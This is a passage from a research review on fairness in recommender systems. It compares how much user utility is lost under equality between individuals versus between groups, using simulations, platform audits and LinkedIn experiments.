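| Usunier and colleagues | Last.fm, MovieLens | groups of users seeing the same item | equal exposure in each group | average distance between groups |

No individual-level result here uses the same data, fairness standard and measure as a group-level result. Usunier and colleagues come close, because they tested both merit-proportional exposure for individual artists and balanced exposure between men and women on the same Last.fm sample. But these objectives also use different fairness standards, so comparing the losses for users under each doesn't isolate the effect of choosing individuals over groups.

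Two further works bring both levels together. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) defines six measures by pairing single items or groups of items with single users, groups of users, or all users at once. Each measure compares the exposure a system gives with a target exposure. The paper illustrates them with six imaginary job recommenders that score about the same on the measure for single jobs and single candidates, but differ on the other five. Systems with similar scores for individuals can thus distribute exposure between groups quite differently.

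The six measures use the same data and standard for individuals and groups, as a fair comparison requires. However, they measure distance from a target, which does not convert into user utility at a fixed rate. The standard is also unusually favorable to users. The measures are based on the expected-exposure framework, whose target is the exposure an ideal system would provide, where more relevant items come first and equally relevant items share their places evenly. A system that meets this target exactly gives users the best possible lists, so users lose no utility at full compliance, whether equality is between individuals or groups.

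Aird, Stefancova and colleagues (2025) show on several data sets, in *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice*, that a system can optimise individual and group fairness for providers jointly. The two kinds of fairness rose and fell together for some groups and moved in opposite directions for others. The researchers use methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Some of them had already applied these methods to recommendation in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024).

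The second finding does not contradict the subset argument, because that argument requires a single standard and Aird and colleagues deliberately combine different definitions of fairness. For instance, if a group makes up a tenth of the providers and its target is a fifth of the exposure, equalising exposure between individuals moves the group away from its target. Joint optimisation also produces only one combined loss for users, so we can't tell how much of it each requirement caused. An experiment would have to run each requirement alone and compare user utility at the same level of inequality to separate the two.

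These studies therefore provide no clean, direct comparison of user utility under the two kinds of equality. But the trade-off curve for individuals lies on or below the curve for groups, so the curve that Do and colleagues draw for single artists on Last.fm also limits how much users could lose under any grouping of those artists. At the same Gini index, users would lose no more when equality is measured between record labels, genres or countries than when it is measured between artists, provided that each artist belongs to one group and counts equally.

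A measured loss from equal group averages also gives a lower limit on the loss from equality between individuals, if the algorithm found the best ranking for the groups. Rio and colleagues' results give such a limit only if each group's target matches its share of the items. If a website reserves half of all places for less popular films, but they make up some other share of the catalogue, equal exposure for every film would miss that target.

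The gap between the two curves grows with the differences in relevance within groups. Artists from one country or on one label vary widely in popularity, so the extra loss from individual equality is probably large on listening data. This is a prediction, but measuring the loss would take little new work. Do and colleagues' algorithm already accepts groups in place of individuals with a similar amount of computation, and the same Last.fm predictions could be used for both curves.

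### What the simulations cannot show

When a simulation treats predictions as true preferences, the list sorted by predicted relevance is the best list by definition, and every departure from it counts as a loss. The simulation therefore cannot show that a fairer ranking serves users better, even if it does.

Errors in the predictions can bias the measured loss either way. Sorting by a noisy score moves items up the ranking when their scores are too high. If the predicted relevances of two artists are 0.8 and 0.6 and the true values are 0.70 and 0.65, the user's true loss from giving them equal exposure is only a quarter of the measured loss. Treating a missing rating as a lack of interest adds to this bias, since films mostly go unrated because people have never come across them.

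The opposite bias comes from placing obscure artists. To give an artist thirty places, the algorithm searches 1,900 users for those with the highest predicted interest, and these predictions are least reliable for artists with few recorded plays. Some users will be chosen only because the model overrated their interest, and they will like the artist less than the simulation assumes. Do and colleagues proved a bound on how much such errors can reduce true welfare, and the bound tightens as the estimates improve, but it does not show which bias is larger in the Last.fm data. They also repeated the experiment on three random splits of the data, but every split uses the same kind of model, so the repetition does not show which bias is larger either.

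The simulations also give each position a fixed weight, so a simulated listener who finds an unknown artist at the top gives the second place as much attention as one who finds an old favourite. A real listener might scroll on or close the page. If they close the page, the artists further down lose exposure too, and a ranking with equal exposure in the simulation becomes unequal in practice. Usunier and colleagues' algorithm relies on fixed weights, and they name models in which attention depends on the items higher up as an open problem for it.

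They also assume that preferences never change, and they list three feedback loops that this leaves out. A website learns from the recommendations it has already made, recommendations can change what people like, and fairness can change what producers choose to make. Any of these could change how much users lose in the long run. For example, showing little-known artists to more people produces data about who likes them, which may improve later recommendations for everyone, but it may also drive away impatient users before that happens.

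Even with fixed preferences, the loss in user utility can change over time. Usunier and colleagues' algorithm serves users as they arrive and adjusts the balance of exposure between items as it goes. With a heavy weight on fairness, exposure was close to its final balance after about ten requests per user, but user utility was still low and kept rising for hundreds more. A website that measured the loss in the first weeks would overestimate the long-run loss, though users in those weeks would have experienced the larger one. Usunier and colleagues suggest raising the weight on fairness gradually, which in their tests kept user utility high throughout but delayed fair exposure for items.

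## Simulations on recorded data: equal utility for users

When a music service improves one listener's recommendations, it normally takes nothing from the others. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey, makes this point about web pages, streamed music and goods in plentiful supply. Scarce things such as jobs are different, because only a few applicants can get a particular job, however many see the advertisement.

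If every user already has the best list the website can make, and the lists don't affect one another, equality can only come from making some lists worse. Suppose the best lists give four users utilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Exact equality leaves each of them with 2. In general, with all utilities taken from the best lists,

price for individuals = 1 − (lowest utility) / (average utility)

price for groups = 1 − (lowest group average) / (average utility)

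In this example, making utility equal between individuals reduces users' total utility by 60%. Making it equal between groups causes no loss if the users with utilities of 2 and 8 form one group and those with 4 and 6 form the other. If one group has the users with 2 and 4 and the other has those with 6 and 8, the loss is 40%.

The welfare function of Do and colleagues never levels down in this way. Without a requirement on items, it gives every user their best list whatever the value of α₁, the parameter that sets how strongly the function favours worse-off users. With an item requirement, each user's list depends on the others', because some users have to be given the less relevant items. On the Last.fm data with such a requirement, lowering α₁ from 1 to 0 and then to −2 reduced both the inequality between listeners and their total utility.

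In reciprocal recommendation, users' utilities depend much more on one another. A place on a dating site's list that goes to one person can't go to another, so the site can take utility from some people and give it to others. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) describes designing such a site as dividing up a limited supply of opportunities to be recommended.

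### Redistribution among Twitter users

Reciprocal recommendation had no standard test data, so Do and colleagues built a task from records of who followed whom on Twitter. The aim was to suggest pairs of people who would follow each other. They kept the 13,000 users with at least 20 mutual links and fitted a model to 70% of the follower links. For each pair, they multiplied the estimated chance that the first person follows the second by the estimated chance that the second follows the first, and used this match probability as the relevance score. As in the Last.fm simulation, they treated the predictions as the truth. Each user got a list of 40 people, and utility again covered both a user's own list and the lists in which they appeared.

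Do and colleagues then varied α, which here applies to everyone. The table compares α = 1, where the welfare function maximises total utility, with α = −5, which strongly favours the worst-off. The averages and shares are calculated from the totals.

| | α = 1 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 17,000 | 6,400 |
| Average per person | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Total for the worst-off tenth | 120 | 280 |
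| Average in the worst-off tenth | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Share of the worst-off tenth | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The utility of the worst-off tenth of users more than doubled, but total utility fell by 62%. The population as a whole lost 66 units of utility for each unit that this tenth gained.

Provided the algorithm came close to the optimum, exact equality between individuals would have caused a loss of at least 62% in these data. If the site could have given all 13,000 people an equal share of 6,400, that outcome would have scored higher on the welfare function, and the algorithm would have selected it.

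Redistribution lowers total utility so much because at α = 1 everyone's own list is already in the best order for them, so the worst-off can gain only by appearing higher on other people's lists. Suppose Ann's list has one place, and her chance of a match is 30% with Ben and 5% with Carl. If Carl replaces Ben, Carl gains 0.05, but Ann loses 0.25 and Ben loses 0.30, so total utility falls by ten times what Carl gains. The worst-off often have low match probabilities with everybody, and helping them takes many swaps like this one.

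### Penalising inequality between users

Do and colleagues compared their welfare function with the standard-deviation penalty, which they applied here to people's utilities. When the penalty's weight β was large, it no longer raised the utility of the worst-off and only lowered everyone else's.

For example, three people might have utilities of 1, 4 and 4 on a site that can't raise the first above 1 but can lower the other two by showing them people they won't match with. If those two each have utility x, the total is 1 + 2x and the standard deviation is 0.47(x − 1). Lowering x by 1 reduces total utility by 2 and the penalty by 0.47β. Once β exceeds about 4.2, the penalty falls by more than total utility does, so the best outcome under the penalty is 1, 1 and 1. The welfare function would keep 1, 4 and 4 at any α.

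The penalty also did worse than the welfare function at settings well short of strict equality. Wherever total utility was more than half the maximum, the welfare function gave the worst-off tenth and quarter of users more utility for the same total. Where the total was within 20% of the maximum, it also gave the worst-off half more.

A result can have a higher inequality index and still be better for users. Do and colleagues compared results in which the worst-off tenth of users had the same utility. The welfare function's results were more unequal, but they had higher total utility and higher utility for the worst-off quarter. Similarly, among Last.fm listeners, the welfare function at α₁ = 0 left the worst-off tenth and quarter about as well off as FairRec did and gave the better-off more, so its Gini index was slightly higher.

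Exposure penalties did worst on the Twitter data. With β at 0.1 or more, penalizing unequal exposure, or exposure out of proportion to merit, always produced results that the welfare function could improve on for the worst-off users without lowering total utility. These penalties control how often a person appears on lists but don't account for whether the people who see those lists are likely matches.

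Do and colleagues repeated the experiment on Epinions, a consumer review site where members could declare which other members they trusted. Results for the 800 members with at least 20 mutual trust links were similar, except that close to the maximum total utility, neither the welfare function nor the equal-utility penalty was better throughout.

### Gini weights and envy

Do and Usunier returned to the Twitter data with their generalised Gini functions. The i-th worst-off of the n people had the weight

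w_i = (1 − λ) + λ(n − i + 1)/n

The worst-off person always has a weight of 1, and the best-off person has a weight of about 1 − λ. In a large population, as λ approaches 1, the weighted sum approaches half of total utility × (1 − Gini index). At that limit, cutting the Gini index from 0.5 to 0.25 justifies losing up to a third of total utility. Since every weight is positive, making some people worse off without making anyone better off always lowers the weighted sum.

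This method traded off total utility against the Gini index better than the earlier welfare function did, and slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty. A second version, with extra weight on the worst-off quarter, gave that quarter the most utility for a given total. These results are unsurprising, because each version optimises the measure that Do and Usunier used to judge it.

The curves Do and Usunier published bear on the 62% figure, but they have no percentages and so don't supply a replacement. The function with α = −5 wasn't designed to minimize the loss from helping the worst-off tenth, and weights aimed at that tenth could probably raise its utility to 280 with a smaller loss.

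Tomita and Yokoyama found a much smaller loss under a milder requirement. Their lists are nearly envy-free, meaning hardly anyone would prefer another person's opportunities to be recommended. They produce these lists by maximising the product of people's utilities on each side of the market in turn, which corresponds to α = 0 in the welfare function. They tested the method on artificial data and on data from a Japanese dating platform and a speed-dating experiment. Maximising matches alone treated people very unequally. The product method almost eliminated envy, though it may produce slightly fewer matches. Even without envy, people can get very different numbers of matches if some are more popular than others.

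Tomita and Yokoyama also point out that a popular person can only meet so many people, however many express interest. The Twitter simulation has no such limit and counts a popular user's thousandth match as much as the first. On a real dating site, moving attention away from the most popular people would probably reduce utility less than it does in the simulation, and might even increase the number of useful matches.

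### Active and inactive users

Studies of equality between groups have mostly looked at ordinary recommendation, and many report that total quality went up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, used three sets of Amazon records, for beauty, grocery and health products, each with 15,000 to 39,000 users. They compared the top 5% of users with everyone else, ranking users by number of interactions, total spending or highest price paid. Active users got much better recommendations. On the grocery data, the neural recommender NeuMF had an average NDCG of 0.68 for the users with the most interactions and 0.36 for the rest.

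To narrow the gap, Li and colleagues reorder the lists after the recommender has made them. For each user, their program chooses ten items from a longer list. It maximises the sum of predicted preferences, subject to a cap on the difference between the two groups' average F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of the ten items that are relevant with the share of the relevant items that made the list.)

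The simulations covered four recommenders on three data sets, with three ways of grouping users. NDCG over all users rose in all 36 combinations, with gains ranging from almost zero to 4.5%. Active users lost heavily, and tightening the cap on the F1 gap between active and inactive users increased both those losses and overall quality. With the cap at zero, NeuMF's NDCG on groceries ended up lower for active users than for inactive ones.

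Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, repeated the experiment with six recommenders on eight data sets. They grouped users by activity, as Li and colleagues had, and also separated the 20% of users with the most popular items in their histories from everyone else. On average, the gap between groups shrank by 42% and overall NDCG rose by 4.4%.

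With the second grouping, overall NDCG fell for five of six recommenders on Last.fm and three of six on Epinions, which the average doesn't show. The table shows two rises and two falls. VAECF is another neural recommender.

| Data and recommender | Better-served group | Its NDCG | NDCG of the others | Overall NDCG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon groceries, NeuMF | most active 5% | 0.683 → 0.500 | 0.361 → 0.392 | 0.389 → 0.401 | +3.2% |
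| Epinions, NeuMF | most active 5% | 0.087 → 0.055 | 0.043 → 0.049 | 0.045 → 0.049 | +8.2% |
| Epinions, VAECF | 20% with most popular items | 0.060 → 0.050 | 0.041 → 0.042 | 0.044 → 0.044 | −1.8% |
| Last.fm, VAECF | 20% with most popular items | 0.081 → 0.054 | 0.050 → 0.053 | 0.056 → 0.054 | −4.3% |

The Amazon scores are much higher partly because the task was easier. Li and colleagues mixed each user's test items with only 100 random ones.

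Even pure levelling down could not have reduced overall utility much in these studies, because the better-served groups are small. If NeuMF's lists for active grocery shoppers had become as poor as everyone else's, the loss would have been 7% by the group formula. The same calculation gives 11% for VAECF on Last.fm, where the actual loss was smaller because the other 80% of users got somewhat better lists.

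### How closing a gap can raise the total

Li and colleagues explain that overall quality rises because inactive users are the large majority, so a small gain for each of them outweighs a large loss for each active user. The arithmetic is right, but this doesn't show where the gain comes from. Removing a good item from an active user's list doesn't add one to anyone else's, so the website could have improved the inactive users' lists and left the active users' lists alone.

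A fairness rule can raise total utility only if the original lists weren't the best possible. A cap on the gap makes the program search for better lists for inactive users. Without the cap, the program only maximises predicted preferences, so it keeps the original lists, which are already optimal by that measure.

In the Amazon experiments, the program also used information that a working website lacks. Rahmani and colleagues note that the method of Li and colleagues assumed access to relevance judgments when it reordered the lists, so it could narrow the gap by moving items known to be relevant to inactive users into their lists. When Rahmani and colleagues instead estimated relevance from the training data, overall quality still rose on average, so this extra information can't account for the whole effect. Their recommenders were weak, with an NDCG of 0.06 or less on both data sets in the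 table, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The shared model is a likely source of the remaining gain. A recommender learns about all users from the same records, and active users supply a disproportionate share of them. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), a survey, argues that active users therefore dominate the model, which lowers overall quality because most users are inactive. If so, changing the training could help inactive users directly, while reordering finished lists helps them only indirectly.

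*Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation, although its groups consist of items. Accuracy increased as the weight on fairness during training rose from 0 to 5, then fell at higher weights. The paper attributes the increase to a correction of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. The trade-off curves in the theory don't show this increase because they start from the best possible lists. A website that starts from biased lists may gain accuracy from its first steps towards equality and lose it only with later ones.

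Closing the gap could also damage the shared model over time. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2026) argue in *Aligning Performance with Contribution* that everyone benefits from the data active users provide, and that parity may discourage these users from taking part by lowering the quality of their recommendations to match other people's. They would group users by estimated contribution to the model and require that groups who contribute more get recommendations at least as good, on average, as those for groups who contribute less. Within each group, quality should be as equal as possible. The contribution score combines a user's number of interactions with how well those interactions fit the model and how strongly they change it, both measured during training.

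Zhang and colleagues use an idealised model in which users choose how much data to provide. In this model, rewarding users for contributing leads to more data and higher total accuracy than giving everyone equal quality. The result is theoretical and depends on users noticing the reward. The researchers add that quality for low contributors should not fall below a reasonable floor, since these users may be new or may value their privacy.

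Their experiments cover three data sets and three recommenders. In most settings their method beat other fairness methods on the score

Q = average quality × alignment / (1 + variance within groups)

where alignment measures how closely the order of the groups by quality matches their order by contribution. Accuracy remained competitive. However, Q barely registers inequality between individuals. For a quality measure between 0 and 1, the variance within a large group can't exceed about 0.25, so even the greatest possible inequality lowers Q by only a fifth. Poor alignment can lower it to zero.

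### Why the figures do not compare directly

Most of the contrast between the 62% loss on Twitter and the 4.4% average gain that Rahmani and colleagues found comes from differences between the studies other than whether they sought equality between individuals or groups. Twitter users, unlike Amazon shoppers, compete for places on one another's lists. The Twitter result also concerns the worst-served tenth of individuals, whereas the "disadvantaged" group on Amazon is 95% of all users, many of whom the website already serves well. The two figures are therefore not good evidence that equality does great harm when applied between individuals but none when applied between groups.

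The studies also measure quality differently. NDCG divides the value of a user's list by the highest value that user could get, so two people whose best lists are worth 8 and 2 both score 1 and count as equal when they get those lists. Do and colleagues use utility without this division, so the same two people are very unequal, and a person with few likely matches counts as badly off even with a perfect list.

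Even on the same Amazon data, requiring equality between individuals instead of groups would make a large difference. A user whose ten recommendations include no relevant item has an NDCG of zero. If the website can't improve the recommendations for at least one such user, exact equality between individuals leaves everybody with zero, a loss of 100% instead of the 7% for groups. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) says equal performance for users of all activity levels is usually impossible in real systems, and gives this as the reason researchers compare group averages.

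*Stairway to Fairness* (2025) is the first empirical study to apply the same measures of recommendation quality and inequality to both groups and individual users. It finds that group measures often hide inequality within groups. The study compares ways of measuring fairness, but it does not measure how much utility users would lose if a website enforced equality between groups or between individuals.

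Whether the total rises or falls depends mostly on how a study treats its predictions. Do and colleagues took the predictions as the truth, so any redistribution on Twitter had to lower the total. Li and colleagues scored their lists against choices they had held back from the recommender, as did Rahmani and colleagues. If Do and colleagues had scored their Twitter lists against held-back follower links, a mild redistribution might have raised the total there too.

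## Audits and working platforms: what group equality leaves unequal

An audit measures how unequal a system's outcomes are now, but not how much users would lose if the system removed that inequality. Suppose one website ranks two applicants with relevance 0.8 and 0.6, another ranks two with relevance 0.8 each, and each always puts the same applicant first. An audit of exposure would find the same inequality on both websites, with exposure of 1 for the applicant ranked first and 0.63 for the other. Equal exposure would lower employers' utility by about 3% on the first website and not at all on the second.

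Audits show how much inequality between individuals remains on a website whose groups are already nearly equal. But to measure users' losses, a company has to change its rankings for some users and compare their responses with other users'.

### The same index for groups and individuals

*Stairway to Fairness*, which compares groups and individual users by the same indices, tests four small language models from 2024 (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) as recommenders of films, job titles and musical artists. The procedure had four steps:

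1. The researchers gave a model up to ten items from a user's history, and up to ten later ones as examples of what to recommend. A second version of the prompt added three personal attributes of the user.
2. They counted a recommendation as relevant if its name closely matched an item that the user chose later.
3. They calculated the NDCG of each user's top ten recommendations.
4. They calculated each index twice, once over the users' scores and once over the average scores of groups.

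The attributes were gender, age and working status for films; degree, field of study and years of experience for jobs; and gender, age and continent for music. Combining all three gave between 12 and 36 groups. For each data set, the table shows the model and prompt with the lowest Gini index, and the same model and prompt had the lowest index for both groups and individuals.

| Data | Test users | Groups | Average NDCG | Users with a relevant item in their ten | Gini index, groups | Gini index, individuals |
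|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 620 | 12 | 0.231 | 37.7% | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Job applications | 523 | 36 | 0.050 | 6.5% | 0.740 | 0.947 |
| Last.fm artists | 16,611 | 29 | 0.463 | 66.1% | 0.139 | 0.461 |

On MovieLens, the groups look nearly equal but the individuals look very unequal. The contrast is even larger on the Atkinson index, which is 0.015 for groups and 0.636 for individuals. Mentioning personal attributes in the prompt usually made little difference. The main exception was Ministral on the music data, where average NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208 and the individual Gini index rose from 0.638 to 0.750. Conventional recommenders gave results similar to those of the language models.

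Most of the inequality between individuals comes from users with a score of zero. If a share z of users score zero and the Gini index among the others is G₊, the index for everyone is

G = z + (1 − z) × G₊

On MovieLens, 62.3% of users had no relevant film in their ten recommendations, so the index could not have been below 0.623 even if all the other users had scored the same. Solving for G₊ gives about 0.2 on all three data sets, so the recommenders performed fairly evenly across the users they helped.

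A user can also score zero through bad luck. If every MovieLens user had the same 37.7% chance of getting a relevant film, the index would still be at least 0.62, even though the system served everyone equally well. Each user has only one list in the test, so the audit can't separate luck from lasting differences in quality. Luck largely cancels out in the average of a big group, so the gap between 0.130 and 0.705 is larger than the gap in how well the system serves people over time.

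The index used also affects which model looks fairest. Llama without personal attributes had the lowest standard deviation between individuals on MovieLens (0.262, against 0.330 for GLM) because it served most users badly, with an average NDCG of only 0.140.

### Why finer groups look less equal

The title *Stairway to Fairness* refers to a rising pattern in the results. Inequality between groups was lowest when the researchers divided users by one attribute, and it generally rose when they combined two and then three. Inequality was highest between individuals, who are groups of one. Inequality within groups hardly changed as attributes were added and was almost as high as inequality between individuals.

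Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because by the averaging argument, splitting groups more finely can't reduce the inequality between them if each group is weighted by its size. In the formulas in Rampisela's thesis, however, the group Gini index weights every group equally, so the smallest of the 12 MovieLens groups, with two members, affects the 0.130 as much as the largest, with 279. With equal weights, finer groups could look more equal, but they didn't in these data.

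Group averages differ partly by chance, especially when the groups are small. With a standard deviation of 0.33 between individuals, the average of 310 randomly chosen MovieLens users would typically be off by about 0.02, and the average of 31 users, the median group size, by about 0.06. The averages of the 12 actual groups had a standard deviation of 0.055. An F-statistic compares differences between groups with differences within them, and should be close to 1 if group membership has no effect. For the MovieLens result in the table it was 0.47, so these groups differed no more than randomly chosen groups would. For the Last.fm result it was 1.8, which is more than chance would usually produce with 16,611 users.

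The job data are too sparse to support many conclusions about groups. Only about 34 of the 523 users had a relevant job among their ten recommendations, and the researchers divided the 523 users into 36 groups with a median of seven members. Many groups therefore averaged zero, and the Gini index of 0.740 across groups mostly reflects how rarely the recommender succeeded.

These figures give some idea of how much quality pure levelling down would remove. The worst-served quarter of the MovieLens groups had an average NDCG of 0.166, so lowering every group to the level of the worst one would remove at least 28% of total quality. Most of that loss would come from removing differences that could be due to chance. Lowering every individual to the lowest individual score, which is zero, would remove all of the quality.

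### Little-known items within groups

Rampisela and colleagues expect similar results for items and their providers. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) uses generalised entropy to split inequality in providers' exposure into between-group and within-group parts for several recommendation methods. An earlier study shows how a group rule can disadvantage some of the items it is meant to help.

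Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo (2023), in *Fairness for All*, tested a reordering method adapted from the one Li and colleagues used for active and inactive users. They called the 20% of items with the most interactions popular and the other 80% unpopular. For each user, the method picks items from a longer list to maximise predicted relevance minus a penalty for unequal exposure between the two groups. They ran it on five data sets with five recommenders.

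On Amazon beauty products, with a neural recommender called MultiVAE, the method halved the gap between the groups and reduced accuracy by 7%. But a score for how little-known the recommended items were, averaged over the two groups, fell from 0.74 to 0.29. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.16 in the popular group and from 0.76 to 0.43 in the unpopular group. Pellegrini and colleagues suggest that users' preference for the better-known items in each group may be responsible. The rule requires more unpopular items, and the program can meet it with the best-known of these. Candidate A3 lost exposure in much the same way in the six-candidate example.

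To correct this, Pellegrini and colleagues multiply each item's predicted relevance by its novelty raised to a power γ, where items with fewer interactions have higher novelty. They tried light, medium and heavy versions, with γ at 0.1, 0.33 and 1. The table shows each version's scores, averaged over five recommenders, on the Amazon beauty data and on Foursquare, a record of visits to shops and other places. An equality score of 1 means that the average popular item and the average unpopular item get the same exposure.

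| Version | Equality between groups | Novelty score within groups | Average change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reordering | 0.05 | 0.74 | – |
| Group rule only | 0.61 | 0.32 | −12% |
| Light correction | 0.79 | 0.40 | −15% |
| Medium correction | 0.94 | 0.53 | −25% |
| Heavy correction | 0.96 | 0.83 | −50% |

Users lost about four times as much accuracy under the heavy correction as under the group rule alone. Some of that loss came from greater equality between groups. With the recommender NeuMF, however, equality between groups was the same in all four reordered versions, so the correction alone caused the extra loss. Going from the group rule to the heavy correction lowered NDCG by a further 24% on the Amazon data and 34% on Foursquare.

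This comes close to directly measuring how much protecting items within groups adds to users' loss, and the result agrees with the theory. The paper's abstract describes the reduction in accuracy as minimal or absent, which fits some of the lighter settings but not the heavy one. All the recommenders were weak, with an NDCG of about 0.01 before any reordering, so gaining or losing a few relevant items could noticeably change these percentages. Novelty is also only a proxy for equality between individuals, because a website could get a high novelty score by recommending the same ten obscure products to everyone while hiding all the others.

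### How unequal attention is on social media

The most extensive audit of a working platform comes from inside Twitter. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) studied more than 100 million authors who posted in August 2021. The researchers counted an impression whenever at least half of a tweet was visible on someone's screen for at least half a second. They also counted likes, retweets, replies, quotes and clicks on the author's profile.

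For every kind of interaction, the Gini index was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. Equal exposure for individuals would cut the top 1%'s share to 1%. A rule that equalizes only the averages for men and women could leave nearly all of this inequality in place, because each group could have its own top 1%. The audit didn't measure merit, so it can't show how much of the inequality a merit-proportional rule would have to remove.

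Lazovich and colleagues also found that impressions were more unequal for tweets from strangers, which Twitter might show because someone the reader followed had liked them, than for tweets from accounts the reader already followed. A new follower gives an author one more direct reader and a path to all of that follower's own followers, so popular authors' impressions grow more than in proportion to their follower counts. The difference between the two sources was largest among authors with few followers and almost disappeared among those with very many. Lazovich and colleagues note that the structure of the network and biases in earlier algorithms may both contribute, but they did not separate the two.

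Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *“Rich-Get-Richer”?*, found that creators' earnings were more unequal on Instagram and YouTube than on Twitter and Patreon, and that typical earnings were lower there. They attribute this to recommendation algorithms that favour top earners. But the platforms also differ in their creators, audiences and ways of paying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

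A smaller audit comes closer to testing whether similar people receive similar treatment. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares posts with identical text in custom feeds on the social network Bluesky. It measures exposure by reciprocal rank (1 for the first position, 0.5 for the second, 0.33 for the third). Posts by authors who were new to a feed scored 0.061 lower, and posts by authors with more previous exposure in the same feed scored higher. Identical text removes many differences in merit but not all, since readers may reasonably care who wrote a post.

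### Whether lower inequality narrows group gaps

Companies often don't know their users' race or age, and collecting this information can be expensive, intrusive or illegal. A company can calculate an index of inequality between individuals without it. If group gaps shrank whenever that index fell, the company could reduce both by working only to lower the index.

The averaging argument guarantees only that inequality between groups can't exceed inequality between individuals. Within that limit, either can change without the other, as Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) show in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*. In their example with six people in two groups, swapping the outcomes of two people from different groups removes the gap between the group averages but leaves the Gini index at 0.25. Transfers within each group lower the index to 0.21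 but don't change the gap.

To find out what happens in practice, Ghosh and colleagues used Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records. They kept 174,600 authors who tweeted at least once in every month of 2021, with 269 million tweets between them. For each day they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were distributed across authors, using the Gini index and the share of the top 1%. They also calculated each demographic group's average and two measures of the gap:

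- the average distance of the group averages from their overall mean
- one minus the lowest group average divided by the highest.

Days with more inequality between authors tended to have larger gaps between groups. The rank correlation with the average distance reached 0.61 for groups defined by one attribute, such as gender, race or age, and 0.78 for groups defined by two. Correlations with the lowest-to-highest measure were weaker, and political affiliation on its own showed no significant correlation.

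These correlations don't show that a website would narrow group gaps by making individuals more equal. Ghosh and colleagues say that showing this would take an experiment, and that their data don't separate unfair treatment from ordinary differences in popularity. Viral tweets could produce much of the pattern. When one tweet gets a million likes, inequality between authors rises that day, and the average for that author's group moves away from the other groups' averages. The average distance also grows whenever total engagement grows, because it isn't divided by the mean. The lowest-to-highest measure doesn't have this problem, which may partly explain its weaker correlations.

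Inequality between individuals and inequity between groups also rose together in simulated social networks. In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) modelled networks in which people prefer to link to popular accounts and to accounts like their own, then ranked the accounts with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, and with Twitter's Who-to-Follow. In *Stairway to Fairness*, the recommender with the lowest Gini index for individuals also had the lowest for groups on every data set, but no individual index consistently ranked the recommenders in nearly the same order as a group index. An individual index may thus help a company choose a system, but it is not a reliable substitute for measuring group gaps.

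### Inequality in LinkedIn's experiments

LinkedIn added a measure of inequality, the Atkinson index, to its A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a feature and compare the results. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes more than a year of this practice, covering thousands of experiments. For each experiment, the researchers compared the index between the two versions for outcomes such as visits or job applications.

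The Atkinson index needs a value for ε, the weight on the worse-off, and LinkedIn's method sets it by asking managers how many visits they would give up for a more equal split. A manager imagines a site heading for a million visits a week, with 95% of them from the more active half of users. Engineers can make the split 70–30, but total visits will fall. The manager states the lowest total they would accept. An answer of 900,000 gives an ε of about 0.22, and an answer of 750,000 gives about 0.5. With ε fixed, a feature that raises the index by 0.01 is about as bad, in that manager's view, as losing 1% of visits.

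These are the losses that managers would accept, which may differ greatly from the losses users would bear. LinkedIn's best-documented example, a feature called Instant Job Notifications, involved no such loss. It notified suitable job seekers within minutes of a vacancy appearing. Engagement rose more among members with weak professional networks than among those with strong ones, inequality fell, and total job interactions increased. Saint-Jacques and colleagues multiplied the published percentages by a random positive number for confidentiality, so the figures show the direction of these changes but not their size.

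Other changes that reduced inequality included a version of the app for slow connections and better notifications for new members. Both also increased average engagement. LinkedIn looked for such improvements without requiring that individuals be equal, so these changes do not test that requirement.

The index also fell, indicating less inequality, when LinkedIn bundled notifications for its most active members, which mainly affected people at the top. Bundling may have been good for them, but the index would also have fallen if it had only driven them away. Saint-Jacques and colleagues also warn that the result depends on who is in the test. If an experiment includes only moderately and very active members and helps the moderately active ones, inequality falls among the participants. It may still rise across the site, because the least active members fall further behind. LinkedIn therefore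 also estimated the effect on all members.

In another case, promoting a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. An experiment that reported only the average effect on users, or on a few large groups of them, would not have shown the increase in inequality.

### Representative rankings for recruiters

LinkedIn imposed a group-level constraint in its search tool for recruiters. The constraint, described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), was meant to make the top of every list reflect the gender balance of all the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If 60% of the qualified candidates are women, for example, the top five should include at least three women and the top ten at least six.

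The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum at the next position, the algorithm adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate among the genders that haven't reached their maximum. Candidates of the same gender stay in order of their scores. Geyik and colleagues did not report inequality between individual candidates.

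They tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018. Half of the recruiters, chosen at random from hundreds of thousands, got the representative lists, and the rest got the ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary lists | Representative lists |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
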